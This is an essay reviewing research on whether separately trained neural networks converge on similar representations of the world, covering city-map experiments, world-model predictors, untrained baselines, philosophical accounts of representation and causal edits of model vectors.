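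The evidence for shared attributes comes from sparse autoencoders, which the paper used to rewrite 30 sets of representations from image, text and multimodal models. For most pairs of an image model and a text model, nearest neighbours matched more closely after this rewriting. The improvement was large for MAE, whose original vectors matched those of other models unusually poorly. Subtracting each model's average vector also improved the match for every pair, which supports the usual practice of centring vectors before comparing them.

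This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because a sparse autoencoder describes any vectors as sums of a few directions, whether or not the network that produced them works that way. The increase in agreement suggests that the rewriting removes differences between models, but other kinds of filtering might remove them too.

The explanation also has a limit when there are more attributes than dimensions, which the paper assumes is usual. The directions then can't all be linearly independent, and a linear map can't recover all the weights. If $m$ attributes varied equally and independently, and the two models had unrelated sets of directions in $d$ dimensions, the best linear map would capture only about

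$$R^2 \approx \frac{d}{m}$$

of the second model's variance. With 1,024 dimensions and 16,384 attributes, the size of the paper's dictionaries, that is about 6%. Real attributes don't vary equally. If a few hundred broad ones, such as being an animal or being outdoors, account for most of the variance, a linear map can carry those across and lose much of the rest. It would then put a photograph of a royal palm among the trees but often miss the exact species, which is roughly how the maps behave.

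## What happens when the world stays fixed and the training tasks change?

Two language models can represent Lyon similarly because Lyon has one position in the world, because both models probably trained on many of the same pages about it, or because both learned by predicting the next token. Researchers can't easily vary these factors separately with natural text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Changing only the task is also hard, because giving a model a new kind of text to predict changes its training data as well.

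One experiment used pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Pairs of small image classifiers were trained on identical pictures, but the attributes they had to name varied. A straight line fitted to the scores gives a CKA (a measure of how similar two networks' internal representations are) of about 0.01 when one network named the shape and the other the digit. The figure rises to 0.33 when each named two attributes, one of them shared, and to 0.65 when both named the shape, digit and colour. But the networks that shared more attributes also had more to learn, so the rise could be due to the overlap, the number of attributes learned, or both. Separating the two effects requires models that each learn several tasks and have none in common.

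### A world made of city coordinates

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained such models. The world is a list of coordinates for 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, placed on a flat map. Each city's name is a random number, so a model can't place cities by their spelling. The models never see the coordinates. They see lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", one character at a time, and learn to predict the next character. If $z_i$ stands for the coordinates of city $i$, each task is a fixed function that turns a few cities' coordinates into an answer:

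$$y = T_k(z_{i_1}, \dots, z_{i_n})$$

There are seven of these functions. The third column below lists changes to the whole map that would leave every answer the same, derived from the functions' geometry. The last column describes how the cities are arranged in a model trained on that task alone.

| Task | Question | Changes that no answer would reveal | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | shifting, turning or mirroring the map | threads |
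| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | the same | often a sheet |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | the same, and resizing | a sheet |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | shifting, turning or mirroring; stretching one axis and shrinking the other to match | arcs |
| Compass | In which of eight directions is one city from another? | shifting and resizing | separate clusters |
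| Inside | Is a city within the outline around some others? | any even stretch or slant | a diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do two line segments cross? | any even stretch or slant | none (the model fails to learn) |

The models are transformers with six layers and 128 numbers per vector. Park generated a million lines for each task, and every training run used 42 million lines in total, however many tasks it included. Park represented each city by joining the layer-5 vectors at the last digit of its number and at the punctuation mark after it, then used linear probes to predict the coordinates and linear CKA to compare the models.

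Raw CKA causes fewer problems here than in the comparisons of vision and language models. All the main models have the same width, and Park compares them at a fixed layer instead of searching for the best one. With 256 dimensions and about 4,500 cities, the formula $d/(n+d)$ gives a chance level of only about 0.05.

### One task at a time

A linear probe could read the coordinates from models trained on six of the seven tasks, with an R² approaching 1 in every case. But the geometry of their representations differed a lot. CKA between models trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, and the model trained on the distance task resembled the others least. Even two models trained on the same task could differ noticeably if they started from different random weights.

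Unfinished training doesn't explain the differences. The arrangement of the cities settled within roughly the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, although the models' answers kept getting more accurate.

The failed crossing model is a useful check. Its CKA with the other models was near zero, even though it received the same city numbers as they did. The digits in those numbers therefore can't account for much of the agreement among the others. (Park did have to leave out cities whose numbers start with zero, because they formed clusters of their own.)

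### Several tasks at once

Models trained on two tasks were much more alike. Their CKA was above 0.84 for every combination in Park's main comparison, and at least 0.89 between runs on the same two tasks. Among models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another on inside and perimeter, the average was around 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. The average was about the same for models trained on three tasks. Models could not learn crossing as their only task, but they could learn it alongside any other task.

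This supports the first cause of convergence that Huh and colleagues propose, which is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They limit their argument to systems built for many tasks and say that special-purpose ones might not converge. Park's single-task models fit that exception.

The tasks alone can't determine the map's shape, though, because later layers can undo any stretching. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports a linear map of the cities in all the models and suggests that training on several tasks enlarges it until it dominates the main directions of variation. In the model trained on all seven tasks, the first few of those directions show a recognisable world map without any probe.

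A simple calculation shows how much enlargement would be enough. Suppose each model's table of inner products is a weighted sum of two tables of equal size, one for the map and one for everything peculiar to that model, with weights $a$ and $b$. If the peculiar parts are unrelated to the map and to each other, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

A CKA of 0.48 means that the map and the rest of the representation have about equal weight. At 0.85, the map has 2.4 times the weight of the rest. The models could therefore converge by giving the map more weight, without learning anything new about where the cities are.

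Theorists have tried to explain why harder training would have this effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that minimal networks that solve the same hard tasks are linked by a linear map, if they use certain common nonlinear functions. Such networks share information, but their representations need not have the same shape, and Park's most interesting pairs have no task in common. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, by Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, addresses shape more directly. It proves that systems that optimally solve several classification tasks of a certain kind represent the underlying factors along roughly perpendicular directions. The theorem is only suggestive here, because Park's models aren't optimal and most of their tasks require a numerical answer.

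Park concludes that the diversity of tasks, not just the amount of data, drives the convergence. The evidence is good but has a gap. All runs were equally long, but a two-task model saw two million different lines, while a single-task model saw one million lines twice as often. Training a single-task model on two million different lines would show whether variety within one task has the same effect.

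Even models with no task in common may need nearly the same knowledge, because several of the tasks overlap in what they require. For example, the distances between three cities are enough to calculate the angles, area and perimeter of their triangle. But the distance model still had a very different arrangement from the others, so requiring similar knowledge isn't enough to produce a similar shape.

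All the models have the same architecture, and other work suggests that architecture matters. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* (2026) trained small transformers and two older recurrent designs, LSTMs and GRUs, on five artificial tasks. On a task with nested brackets, CKA, an index of similarity, was 0.90 between the recurrent designs but 0.55 to 0.68 between them and the transformers. The transformers also performed worse, so ability may explain part of the gap. Some similarity between architectures remained even when every model performed near chance.

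It is harder to say how much Park's result explains about language models. Every answer in Park's data is correct and depends on the coordinates. In ordinary text, very few words depend on where a city is, and language models learn many other things about cities. That may be why the main directions in Llama-2 separate kinds of entity rather than show a map, even though predicting text from the web involves far more than seven tasks.

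### New cities that don't join the map

Park next tested whether the seven-task model could add 100 invented cities to its map. The cities, collectively called Atlantis, were in the Atlantic Ocean around 35° north and 35° west. If all seven tasks use one map, questions of a single kind should be enough to place the cities on it. For example, if the model has learned a city's position from angles, it should also be able to give the city's distance from Paris.

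Each fine-tuning run used 100,000 questions of one kind involving Atlantis. It also included 20,000 of the original questions, to prevent forgetting, and a few hundred reminders of each task. For tasks with numerical answers, Park scored the improvement as

$$\frac{\log(e_0/e)}{\log(e_0/e_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $e_0$ is the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, $e$ is the error afterwards and $e_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the error on ordinary cities. If the error starts at 1,000 and ordinary cities have an error of 10, reducing it to 100 scores 0.5.

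Fine-tuning on angles improved the answers about Atlantis in every task, while fine-tuning on distances improved only the distance answers. In general, learning carried over better between two tasks if models trained on each task alone had a high CKA with each other. This is surprising because the fine-tuned model had trained on all the tasks together and seemed to have a single map.

Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks. The expected result on each task was the better of the two results from fine-tuning on either member of the pair alone. Every pair that fell clearly short of this included distance. Each pair had the full 100,000 questions for both of its tasks, so a lack of useful examples can't be the reason. Adding distance questions therefore made the model worse at using what it learned from the other questions.

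The probe results suggest the cause. Park fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times as large after fine-tuning on pairs of tasks that included distance as after fine-tuning on other pairs. With distance and perimeter, for example, the Atlantis cities lay off the surface formed by the ordinary ones, but with angle and compass they lay on it.

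Two controls rule out simpler explanations. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed the Atlantis cities as accurately as any others, so their location isn't the problem. Doubling the model's width also didn't remove the harm caused by distance questions.

Park interprets this to mean that fine-tuning on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. The model may already have had a separate way of computing distances, even though its map looked clean, or fine-tuning may have created one. Moving an old city's vector along the map directions would help show which. If the angles changed as they should but the distances didn't, the model had the separate method before fine-tuning.

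A high CKA over the old cities doesn't guarantee that each task will treat new cities in the same way. Two models could match almost perfectly on the 5,075 old cities and then store the next hundred differently. However, the experiment tests learning and doesn't show that the tasks use different maps when the model answers questions about old cities. Distance is the only one of the seven tasks that harms the integration of new cities in this way, so Park's broader category of "divergent tasks" rests on one example. Park describes the link between low CKA and poor integration as a correlation.

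### Predicting the results of actions

In robotics, a world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after it acts. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning to make such predictions makes different networks' internal states more similar.

They used an existing design called DINO-WM. A frozen image encoder turns each frame of a video into vectors $z_t$, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor $\psi$, receives recent frames and actions $a_t$ and predicts the next frame's vectors. Training minimises

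$$\lVert \psi(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

To plan, the system generates many sequences of actions and chooses one whose predicted result is close to the goal. The researchers kept the predictor's design the same and changed the encoder, using four sizes of DINOv2, the caption-trained SigLIP, MAE, and a ResNet, which has an older convolutional design. They tested these in five simulated environments: two for navigation (PointMaze and Wall), one for pushing an object (PushT), and two for handling rope and loose grains.

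The first three columns below show the share of goals the planner reached after ten rounds of training. The last two show errors, so lower is better.

| Encoder | PointMaze | Wall | PushT | Rope | Grains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2, three larger sizes | 0.72–0.74 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.88–0.90 | 1.11–1.19 | 0.48–0.60 |
| SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.42 |
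| MAE | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.73 | 0.85 |

The predictor for the smallest DINOv2 served as the reference, and mutual kNN measured how closely the other predictors' internal states matched it. The predictors for the larger DINOv2 versions matched it best from early in training. Those for SigLIP and MAE started with lower scores and moved towards it in most environments, while the scores for ResNet's predictor stayed low. The order was broadly the same when the SigLIP or MAE predictor was the reference. It also broadly held when training ran for up to 50 rounds, though the scores didn't keep rising.

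Similar encoders could produce similar predictors even if training contributed nothing, so the researchers also compared the encoders and found that they resembled each other. After one round of training, the predictors usually resembled each other less than the encoders had, but by the tenth round the similarity had often partly or fully recovered. In several environments, the predictors became less like their own encoders over the same period, so they weren't simply returning to their encoders' arrangements.

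This is decent evidence that training brings the predictors together after first driving them apart, but weaker evidence that they end up more alike than the encoders were. It also doesn't show that actions are the cause. Training the same predictors with shuffled actions would show how much of the effect comes from learning what actions do and how much from training on the same videos.

Li and colleagues attribute ResNet's low scores to its architecture, but its poor planning could also explain them. In PointMaze, the one environment where ResNet planned about as well as the larger DINOv2 versions, plots of its internal states also looked more like those of the transformers.

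### Joining two predictors

The researchers also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, using small trainable networks at the join and at the output. These are the planner's success rates:

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
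| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

PointMaze is a lenient test, since ResNet reached a success rate of 0.76 there without stitching, so the good results in that environment should be read with caution. Wall is harder, and every stitched predictor except SigLIP with MAE had a substantially lower success rate there than its second half had achieved alone. All the rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 attempts each, so small differences may be noise.

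The researchers also report a retention score, which divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two original rates. The score makes the results look better than they are. For SigLIP followed by MAE in Wall, the score is 0.50/(0.86 × 0.56), or 1.04, although the stitched predictor succeeded less often than either original.

The researchers suggest that the failures with MAE in front occurred because MAE's first half lacks information needed for planning. But it reached 0.56 with its own second half, so it must pass on enough information for that score. The other second halves apparently couldn't use the information in that form, even after a small nonlinear network had translated it. A shared training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that networks can exchange their internal states.

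Like Park's experiments, these use small networks and clean data, and even the longest-trained predictors each learned only one simulated environment. Unlike natural video, the simulators record the true position of every object. Comparing each predictor's neighbours with the neighbours in those true positions would show whether the similarity between predictors reflects where objects are or something else, such as how the frames look.

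## Is convergence good evidence that a model represents the world?

Park's models learned about the same cities because Park set them up that way. When two ordinary language models arrange cities alike, researchers have to infer the cause. The case for treating such agreement as evidence that the models represent the world has three steps:

1. Separately trained models arrange the same items alike.
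2. The best explanation is something that the models have in common.
3. What they have in common is the world.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, by Ramidi and Scharp (2026), cites growing evidence that independently trained systems "come to represent the world in the same way", then rephrases this as the claim that their embeddings share a geometry. Similarity scores measure only how much geometry the systems share, not whether that geometry represents the world.

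The argument resembles convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successful theories gradually reveal the world's structure. Landau and Keren point out that Huh and colleagues invoke this view. They also describe a more modest reading of the platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data. That reading does not settle the argument's third step.

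### How much should agreement change our minds?

Agreement supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose we give equal probability to two hypotheses about a pair of models: that they represent the world, and that they only track which words occur together. We expect them to agree with probability 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.8 on the second. If they do agree, the probability of the first becomes

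$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

The observation barely changes the probability of the first hypothesis, because both hypotheses predicted it. If ten pairs of models each supplied independent evidence of this strength, that probability would rise to 0.76. But the evidence wouldn't be independent, because word statistics that make one pair agree will probably make the other nine agree too. By contrast, a single result with a probability of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second would raise the probability of the first to 0.86.

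Nobody knows the real figures. What matters is whether the rival explanations predict agreement about as strongly as a shared world does.

### Shared text, spelling and measurement

The most serious rival explanation for convergence is that the models were trained on similar text. A recognisable layout can't rule out statistical association as its source, because static word vectors also contain a crude map, and regular word counts are enough to produce a ring of months. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, nevertheless takes the clear layout of Llama-2's maps and timelines to suggest that they "go beyond mere statistical associations". Separately trained models of different languages also match each other, which identical documents can't explain, but similar content still could, because English and Japanese articles about France cover many of the same facts.

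Shared tokenization is a weaker alternative explanation for convergence. It could lead models to group names by spelling, but Llama 3 and Mistral tokenize numbers differently and still have the same circles for digits, and the cities in Park's study had random numbers for names. Spelling may add to the agreement on real place names, but it can't fully explain convergence.

Flawed measurement would undermine the first step rather than the third, since models may agree less than the scores suggest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calibrated the scores and found that most of the growth in global similarity disappeared, but agreement between neighbourhoods remained.

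### What untrained networks share

The effect of architecture is easier to isolate, because an untrained network already has its architecture. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with untrained versions of the same designs. They used 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They took each model's vector at the last token of each prompt, then compared models using linear CKA and the share of nearest neighbours the models had in common.

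| Networks | Problems | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | all 800 | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | all 800 | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Trained | 201 that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Trained | 224 that at least 10 models solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |

The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between trained models comes from their architecture and that training makes models less alike.

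The CKA scores were not corrected for width. The vectors were centred, and permutation tests were used to check whether key differences were significant, but neither step removes the chance level, which is about 0.79 for pure noise with 800 problems and 3,000 dimensions. The chance level is lower for activations that vary mostly along a few directions. If training concentrates the variation in this way, the untrained networks had a higher chance level than the trained ones, and the raw scores exaggerate the gap.

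Width can't explain the whole gap, though, because the chance level for shared neighbours is about 1% at any width, and the untrained networks scored higher on that measure too. Shared wording in the prompts is a likely cause. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so its last vector is roughly a random mixture of the words in the prompt. Prompts with many words in common therefore get similar vectors in any such network. Training could weaken this wording-based agreement between networks while creating agreement based on something else.

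The result may also depend on the layer. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for trained models in the middle layers, compared with 0.864 for untrained networks. They also report a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, and take this as evidence that overlapping tokenization isn't the source of convergence. But even noise would score above zero with so many dimensions. It's more likely that every prompt ended with the same token, which would leave no variation to compare at that layer.

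This doesn't directly contradict Huh and colleagues, who compare stronger trained models with weaker trained ones, not untrained ones. But it means a high raw score is evidence of learning only if it beats an untrained baseline.

### Agreement without shared reasoning

Usama and Chang found that models were less alike on problems they solve than on problems they don't, as the last two rows of the table show. We might expect the opposite if models became similar by representing the world accurately. Pairs of models were also more alike when both were wrong (a CKA of 0.959) than when both were right (0.897). Two further models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, fit the same pattern.

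The pattern varies by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems, by 0.122. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

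Group size could also produce such a reversal. Uncorrected CKA rises as the number of items falls, so the smaller group within a subject gets a higher score. In a subject that most models find easy, the smaller group contains the hard problems, and in a difficult subject it contains the easy ones. (For all subjects combined, the groups of 201 and 224 are too similar in size for this to matter.)

Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Late layers also prepare the next token, so differences in vocabulary or answer format could lower the score even if two models reasoned in the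 same way.

In Usama and Chang's last test, a probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether other models' answers were correct. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. They call the shared information about correctness "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has little effect on the answer.

This evidence is thin. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probe had found little to delete. Only five problems were solved by all 14 models, which limited the first test. A model can also give a right answer without representing that it is right. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a correctness direction that does affect outputs. In all six models it tested, steering along this direction had an effect at least four percentage points larger than steering along control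 directions.

The study gives good reason not to treat raw similarity as a sign of shared reasoning. Its evidence about which information models use is much weaker, and it didn't test maps or timelines.

### Word statistics may be a way of representing the world

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that a model may represent the world by tracking word statistics. In the calculation with invented numbers, these were alternatives, and Gurnee and Tegmark also describe the debate as one between superficial statistics and representations that reflect the real world.

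Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, explain why patterns in text reflect where places are and when events happened. People's experience is local because the physical world is, so they tend to mention nearby places together, and events from the same period together. A model that learns these patterns therefore learns something about the places and times themselves. In the same way, a mercury thermometer responds directly only to the volume of the mercury, but it measures temperature because temperature controls that volume.

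The comparison holds only where the text is accurate. Louwerse and Benesh predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*, so text can have geographical structure without describing real places. Heinzerling and Inui's data on years of death include Spock, the *Star Trek* character, who dies in 2263. A direction that places him on the same timeline as real people tracks, at best, the years of death given in texts. For well-documented people, the distinction between those years and the real ones makes no practical difference.

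The reply is persuasive for coarse maps and dates, where the facts strongly affect what people write. It also means that if two models agree because of word statistics, their agreement wouldn't show whether they represent the world, even though both might. Heinzerling and Inui note that language models have no senses, so the best one can hope for is that their representations have the same structure as the things they describe.

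### What makes a vector about a city?

Landau and Keren use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why correlating with the world isn't enough to represent it. Suppose that seeing a dog causes a certain brain state, and that seeing a horse in poor light might cause it too. If causes alone fixed what the state means, it could mean "dog, or horse in poor light", and then it would never be wrong, even when a horse caused it. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

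A model's vector for Lyon raises the same difficulty. It may correlate with Lyon's position, with the French words that appear near its name, and with what encyclopedias say about it. Finding a similar vector in a second model doesn't show which of these the vector represents, because the second vector would correlate with the same things.

One influential answer, *teleosemantics*, ties meaning to function. On the classical version associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents what it evolved to help an organism respond to. Language models didn't evolve in this way. A related problem is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Because the copy has no history, its thoughts would be about nothing on this theory. On Nicholas Shea's more flexible account, a system can acquire meaningful states through learning and feedback, provided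 that those states reliably guide its successful behaviour.

On an account like Shea's, what a model represents depends heavily on what counts as success. A language model's initial training rewards it for predicting text. If most texts give the wrong year for a battle, the model does best by learning the wrong year, which suggests that its timeline is about what people write. Later training that rewards true answers could tie the same vectors more closely to the events themselves. Landau and Keren don't go as far as Shea, but they recommend studying what a representation does in particular tasks and which parts of the network use it.

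They also connect the disjunction problem with chance correlations in large models, but these are different problems. More data would expose a chance correlation. If texts always state Lyon's position correctly, however, no amount of data about cities could separate its true position from the stated one.

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, accepts that models converge but rejects the platonic interpretation. Kernels record only how items relate, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive is a co-occurrence statistic, so the mathematics doesn't require an ideal reality behind the data. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which the members of a category may have overlapping resemblances but no single feature common to all. On this reading, vision and language match because people use both in practices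 that the physical world constrains. The shared geometry reflects those practices at one point in time, and they change.

This idea fits months and decimal digits, which are conventions, better than it fits cities, whose locations don't depend on how people write about them. Researchers could test it by training models on texts from different periods. If it is right, the arrangement of social categories should change more between periods than the arrangement of cities.

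A related objection is that people choose what models learn from, so convergence among today's models is weak evidence that any sufficiently capable learner would develop the same concepts. People photograph and write about things that interest them, mostly at a scale they can see and handle. ImageNet contains dogs and chairs but no quarks or galaxies. A model trained only on quantum simulations might have no use for the concepts that current models share. Adding medical scans and satellite pictures would widen the range, but people also chose what those instruments record. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that these models have learned where cities are.

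### The same outputs from different insides

Two networks can behave alike on every ordinary test even if they organise their knowledge differently. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that conventional training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. These are fractured because information that belongs together is split into separate pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it.

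Suppose a model has a separate latitude direction for each country, and the French one also affects the populations of French towns. A probe could combine these directions into an excellent map. But moving the vectors along the French direction would move only French places and would also change their populations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

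Similarity scores and probes are forms of observation, so telling such models apart requires moving places inside them.

### Moving Tokyo

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried this with two small language models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They fitted a probe $f$ for latitude and longitude, chose a target location $y$, and repeatedly adjusted a city's vector $h$ to bring the probe's reading closer to the target:

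$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t),\, y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's error. In one test, they edited GPT-Neo's internal representation of Tokyo to move it towards Buenos Aires. They had trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. After the edit, the classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but its answer didn't change. Because the classifier isn't part of GPT-Neo, this shows that the edit affected the last layer, but not that GPT-Neo used the changed information.

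Chen and colleagues' second test checked which word GPT-Neo predicted after a place name and "is located in the country of". Moving places closer to their true positions raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better spatial information couldn't help much, but losing that information could hurt a lot.

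The procedure could also cause this asymmetry. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target shrinks the error by a fixed percentage, and each step away increases it by the same percentage. If that percentage were 10, the experiment's 80 steps would reduce the error to 0.02% of its original size in one direction and multiply it by about 2,000 in the other. Such a large change would probably ruin the model's answers whatever the direction represented. Random noise made no difference in the classifier test, but a fair control for the second test would need random changes as large as the edits.

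### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui's results are more convincing because the models' answers change gradually. They asked four models for people's birth and death years and for the population, elevation, latitude and longitude of places. They looked for directions in each model's vectors that predicted the model's own answer, whether or not it was true. Two to six dimensions contained almost all of the information that predicted the answer. R² was between 0.75 and 0.91 for birth years and between 0.67 and 0.83 for latitude, but 0.43 or less for elevation.

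To test whether a direction $u$ affects the answer, they added a multiple of it to the vectors at and around the name:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

They did this in five neighbouring layers, because later layers can partly repair an edit to a single one. The table shows the years that Llama 2 13B gave for the birth of the philosopher Karl Popper, for two of the directions:

| Strength of the edit | Most predictive direction | Fifth direction |
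|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 (correct answer) | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

One direction best predicted the answer, but another changed it most smoothly. For the German town of Zittau, editing raised the model's answer for the population from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. On 100 test items per property, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the answer averaged 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude.

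The edits also changed answers about other properties. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others, compared with 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. Some spillover makes sense, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of the directions represent larger or smaller numbers in general. If so, an edit along a "latitude" direction might raise the number the model gives without changing its representation of where the city is.

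Experimenters could ask a different question after the edit to test whether it moved the city on an internal map or only pushed the model toward larger numbers. Suppose they move Lyon north. If the model's answers about Lyon's climate, its country and whether it is north of Paris all depend on one map, they should change together. An edit that only pushed the model toward larger numbers would not change them.

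*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related experiment on spatial relations between objects, such as "above" and "left of". Editing positions in a three-dimensional subspace changed the model's answer as intended in 74.3% of cases, and in all 100 cases for "above". But the edits came just before the model produced its answer, so they might have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal representation of where the objects are.

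### When an edit fails

A failed edit doesn't prove that a model ignores a property. For a small edit $v$ to a vector $h$, the change in the scores for the next token is approximately

$$\Delta\,\text{scores} \approx J_h v$$

where the matrix $J_h$ describes how the rest of the network responds near $h$. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that the network responds strongly to only a few directions, that these vary with context, and that linear probes often pick directions with little effect. Restricting the probes to the sensitive directions improved the median success of edits by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The weak effect on Tokyo could therefore reflect a poor choice of direction.

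An edit that works in one context may have a different effect in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), an edit that steered a model's answers to questions about chakras had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after a long conversation.

Still, careful edits can separate information that a model uses from information that is only present. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how strongly verbs favour one sentence structure over another, which is a matter of degree, like latitude. Editing this preference in language models' internal vectors shifted which structures the models preferred. The same vectors contained an error signal that could in principle help a model learn from its prompt, but this signal did not affect what the models produced.

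### Other models and new places

Heinzerling and Inui found similar effects in two sizes of Llama 2, in Falcon 7B and in Mistral 7B. This is better evidence of shared use than a high similarity score, but they fitted the directions separately in each model. A stricter test would fit a rotation between two models on ordinary words, apply it to the first model's latitude direction, and edit the second model along the rotated direction. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* used this method to transfer vectors for individual words. A latitude direction would have to work for every city, so success would be harder to explain by separate associations with each country.

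Another test would use places that are new to the model. Barenholtz left out whole continents, but these were new only to the probe. An experimenter could tell a model that an invented town lies an hour's drive north of Lyon, then ask whether the town is closer to Geneva or Marseille. The model might get this right by reasoning in words, so the experimenter would also need to check that a probe fitted to real cities puts the town in the right place and that moving the town's vector changes the answer. A model can have a clean map of familiar places and still fail such a test, as Park's seven-task model did when it learned about new cities from distances alone.
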